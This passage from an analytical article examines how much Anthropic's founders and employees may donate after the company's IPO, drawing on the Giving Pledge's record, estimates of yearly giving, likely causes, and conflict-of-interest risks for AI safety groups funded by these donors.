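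Living signers had given much less. The 32 original US signers who were still billionaires had given an average of 17.8%. Only Laura and John Arnold had given more than half, with $4.76 billion given and $2.93 billion left. That is 62%, still below the 80% that Anthropic's founders have promised. But living signers still have time to give, so their record is weaker evidence than that of the dead.

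If the seven cofounders gave away 43% of their shares, charities would get about $88 billion at the December 3 price, instead of the full $163 billion. At 17.8%, they would get $36 billion.

The Giving Pledge disputes the report. In a statement quoted in *Bill and Melinda French Gates and Warren Buffett's Giving Pledge* (Lutz 2025), it said the report relied on incomplete data and left out gifts to foundations and other intermediaries. The second objection seems mistaken, because Collins and colleagues estimate that the 2010 signers gave $206 billion, including $164 billion to private foundations. The Arnolds met the pledge mostly through gifts to their own foundation.

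The complaint about data is fair, and the researchers largely concede it. Donor-advised funds do not have to disclose their donors, so the researchers found only $5 billion in gifts to them, which they call an undercount. Some of the report's figures are also inconsistent. It counts 22 signers who died, but lists 8 who met the pledge and 13 who did not, which makes 21. It says the 22 were worth $43.4 billion in total when they died, yet puts 14 of them at $59 billion.

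The formula also understates giving when a donor's remaining wealth grows, because it counts gifts at their value when made and remaining wealth at its latest value. If someone gave away half of their shares in 2010 and the price then quadrupled, the formula would show that they had given 20%. The Giving Pledge's true record is therefore probably better than 8 out of 22, though nobody has published a count that shows how much better. Taryn Jensen, the pledge's interim lead, told Fortune that many signers have already met their commitments, but Angelo (2026), in *Peter Thiel is actively convincing billionaires to abandon The Giving Pledge*, reports no number from her.

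Anthropic's founders promised a percentage of their equity, so outsiders could measure their progress in shares and avoid this distortion. But the founders may face less pressure from their peers than the people who signed the Giving Pledge in 2010 did. Only 4 people or families joined the pledge in 2024 and 14 in 2025, and the investor Peter Thiel says he has encouraged signers to withdraw.

### Will AI donors move faster?

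Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy at the Urban Institute, told Pollard that AI wealth comes with a sense of "extreme peril" and of great promise, which should make its owners feel more urgency about giving than earlier donors did. Someone who expects AI to transform the world within a few years has little reason to plan a foundation that will outlive them. But Soskis also notes that few technology executives have managed to give everything away.

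Adam Nash, the chief executive of Daffy, expects AI workers to give more quickly because they already see the technology's effects. Daffy provides donor-advised funds to Anthropic's staff, so he knows these donors well but also has a commercial interest in their giving. A gift to a Daffy fund might count as fast giving even if no charity receives a grant from it for years.

David Callahan, the editor of Inside Philanthropy, told Transformer that earlier technology billionaires had often waited until retirement to start their philanthropy, but that the Facebook cofounders Dustin Moskovitz and Mark Zuckerberg changed expectations by starting theirs around the time of the company's IPO.

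But Callahan adds that very rich people tend to give modestly at first because they are busy and have too many options. This applies especially to people still running a fast-growing AI company. Kumar Garg is the president of Renaissance Philanthropy, which matches donors with scientific projects. He told Pollard that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard" and does not follow automatically from having it.

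Callahan still expects Anthropic's donors to follow through eventually, because he thinks $14 billion is too much to leave to a child. Leif Wenar, a Stanford philosopher and harsh critic of effective altruism, also expects them to mostly honor their pledges. Émile Torres, another critic, points to "value drift", in which people's commitments weaken over time, and says it has already happened to leading figures in the movement.

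One skeptic on an effective altruism forum offered to bet at even odds that Dario Amodei would report less than $1 billion in donations before June 2027. Because of the lockup, Amodei could easily fall short of that amount by then and still fulfill his whole pledge later.

### From a pool of shares to a yearly amount

Pledged wealth is a stock, an amount that exists at one moment. Charities live on a flow, the amount that arrives each year. To convert one into the other, Ransohoff added up three pools of money in May 2026 and assumed that their owners would want to spend 10% a year:

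| Source | Assets | 10% a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI Foundation | $220 billion | $22 billion |
| Anthropic's cofounders | $90 billion | $9 billion |
| Anthropic's employees, with the match | $60 billion | $6 billion |
| Total | $370 billion | $37 billion |

The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI and owns 26% of it. Anthropic's founders and staff account for about 40% of the total, or $15 billion a year. Ransohoff also describes a case in which both companies double in value and donors spend 15% a year, bringing the total to more than $100 billion a year.

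She assumed that the founders owned 13% of Anthropic, while the S-1 implies about 10%, and her figure for employees was also too high as a share of the company. The rise in the share price has more than offset these overestimates. At the December 3 price, the founders' and employees' pledges and the match come to about $260 billion, and 10% of that each year is $26 billion.

The assumed 10% is harder to defend. Nick Allardice, head of GiveDirectly, which gives cash to people in poverty, objects that the ultra-wealthy have so far given only about 1.2%, according to *What if the third wave is a puddle*. If that is a yearly rate, it would reduce the $26 billion to about $3 billion. In Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, one contributor accepts that these donors may spend about 10% a year but warns that outcomes could vary very widely.

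Ransohoff based her rate on payouts from foundations and donor-advised funds, which hold money that donors have already given up. The rate suits the OpenAI Foundation and may suit the employees' pledges once those shares are in funds, but it does not suit the founders, who still own nearly all of their shares and can keep them as long as they like.

It seems more reasonable to assume different rates of giving for employees and founders. If each year employees' pledges and the match pay out 10%, and the founders give 1.2% of their $204 billion in stock, charities would receive about $12 billion a year, or about 2% of what Americans gave in 2025. Giving would not reach that rate before 2028, since the founders' lockup runs through most of 2027. A fall in the share price would reduce the amount, and the founders could multiply it by giving quickly.

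Ransohoff calculates that $50 billion a year would cover the budgets of 100 organizations the size of GiveWell, which recommends cost-effective charities, and she expects donors to hold back if they cannot find enough compelling projects. Hughes-Smith (2026), in *The Third Wave of American Philanthropy?*, calls this the absorption problem and would not rely heavily on her figures, given the record of the Giving Pledge.

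One of Ransohoff's readers replied that the United States already has more than 1.5 million nonprofits, most with budgets under $500,000 a year. The reader argued that $50 billion could fund 200,000 grants of $250,000, and that the real shortage is of organizations that impress technology donors. The arithmetic seems right, but donors who want measurable results would find it very hard to choose and check 200,000 recipients.

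### Which causes are likely to benefit

The donors' connection to effective altruism is the best clue to their preferences. Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and is married to Daniela Amodei, cofounded both GiveWell and the grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. Transformer reports that Dario Amodei and Jack Clark have signed a public pledge to give at least 10% of their income to effective charities. Nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in February 2026, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence lab combined.

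These ties are weaker evidence than they may seem, because both Amodeis have distanced themselves from the movement and 30 people are a tiny part of a staff of 5,300. The association has also become a political liability. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) describes sharp criticism from the Trump White House. A former official there mocked a 2010 blog post in which Dario Amodei judged an adult's death to be two or three times worse than an infant's.

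Effective altruists mainly support global health, animal welfare and work to reduce long-term risks, including those from AI. GiveWell's top charities provide malaria medicine, bed nets, vaccines and supplements to children in poor countries. Woo reports in *What the Anthropic IPO Could Mean for Shrimp Welfare* that groups working on neglected causes are preparing too.

Forecasts of how the money will be divided are little more than guesses. One outside forecaster, writing after Anthropic's May funding round, estimated that 17% of the founders' stake will go to worthwhile AI safety work. That would be about a fifth of their pledge, or $35 billion at the December 3 price. The same forecaster expects AI safety nonprofits to receive about $1.6 billion from all donors in 2026, so the founders alone could fund more than 20 years at that level.

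The forecaster also guessed that employees owned 24% of Anthropic and had pledged 65% of their holdings. Employee pledges would then amount to almost 16% of the company, more than ten times the estimate based on the S-1. The guess about the founders can't be checked this way, but it deserves similar caution.

The gifts announced so far do not follow the expected pattern. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on November 20 that at least one cofounder would soon donate to Trump Accounts, a government savings program for children, according to Pollard. Canelakes lists several commitments by Anthropic itself:

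- $200 million to study and address AI's effects on the labor market
- $150 million for Claude Corps, a fellowship in which people early in their careers help nonprofits adopt AI
- $50 million for nonprofits in the San Francisco Bay Area through 2027, by way of a donor-advised fund at a local foundation, with the first $500,000 going to a food bank, a winter shelter and other groups

The company also gave $40 million in 2026 to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards, but that is political spending. These are all corporate choices, so they are poor evidence of what founders and employees will do with their own shares.

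### Can AI safety groups stay independent?

Some of the likely recipients are supposed to monitor Anthropic. The company's safety policy recommends that independent bodies review AI developers' safety claims, and it requires that these reviewers have no financial interest in Anthropic. But Transformer reports that Karnofsky, who led work on the policy, has acknowledged that the company's employees could become a major source of donations for such groups.

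A reviewer that depends on these donors may hesitate to publish a damaging finding because it could offend them and, if their funds still hold Anthropic stock, shrink the pool of money for future grants. Wenar warns that paying people to hold you accountable always carries risks. The donations may also affect which groups exist. Organizations that want to pause AI development, such as PauseAI, are unlikely to get much of this money, while those whose work fits Anthropic's approach could grow quickly.

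The most sensitive groups could refuse the money. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, does not take donations from AI companies, their executives, or people it works with directly on major risk decisions. It told Transformer that its practice is generally stricter than that. But several other safety groups have published no policy on gifts from AI company staff, and groups that refuse the money may struggle to compete for researchers with those that accept it.

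Donors could also have their funds sell the Anthropic shares soon after the lockup. This would remove the financial link to the company and protect charities if the stock crashed, but it would not remove the personal ties or the shared outlook.

A third reply is that AI safety already depends too heavily on one source. Coefficient Giving has admitted that it provides a large share of the field's funding and has asked for more donors to correct its blind spots. Its main backers, Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, were early investors in Anthropic, though Pollard reports that they moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally. Hundreds of new donors could make the field more diverse if they make their own decisions, but they will add to the concentration if they all hand their money to the same few advisers.

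### Giving before the money arrives

The prospect of so much new funding has already changed how some people donate. In December 2025 Jeff Kaufman, who directs a biosecurity project called SecureBio Detection, argued that donors with similar priorities should give more at once. Suppose a charity will receive $1 million from others this year and $10 million next year, and you have $200,000 to give:

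| | This year | Next year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Give everything now | $1.2 million | $10 million |
| Split it evenly | $1.1 million | $10.1 million |

The $100,000 that differs between the two plans adds 9% to the charity's budget this year but only 1% next year. Early money also lets an organization hire and train people, so it can use later money well.

The argument depends on the new money arriving soon, in large amounts, and at the charities you would have chosen. Kaufman recognized that Anthropic might fail, that its IPO might take a long time, or that its employees might prefer other causes. The IPO came before June 2027, the date a prediction market then favored, but because of the lockup, donors still have several months to give before most employees do. The argument is much weaker for someone who supports a cause that Anthropic's donors will probably avoid, such as a campaign to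 pause AI.

One reader raised the further objection that large grantmakers also see these donations coming and should already be shifting their spending earlier, until an extra dollar does as much good in one year as in the next. If they do this well, small donors gain little by giving sooner.

Coefficient Giving has since done something like this. According to *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell USD1 billion*, it announced $1 billion for GiveWell on July 23, 2026. That is about twice what Ransohoff estimates GiveWell spends in a year. Pollard links the increase to expected new funding. Coefficient has also reorganized to attract outside donors. It now has separate funds for causes such as global health, AI safety and animal welfare, open to people who want to give more than $250,000 a year.

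If Anthropic's donors give later than expected, or to other causes, charities that expanded their programs with Coefficient's early funding in 2026 may have to shrink them again.
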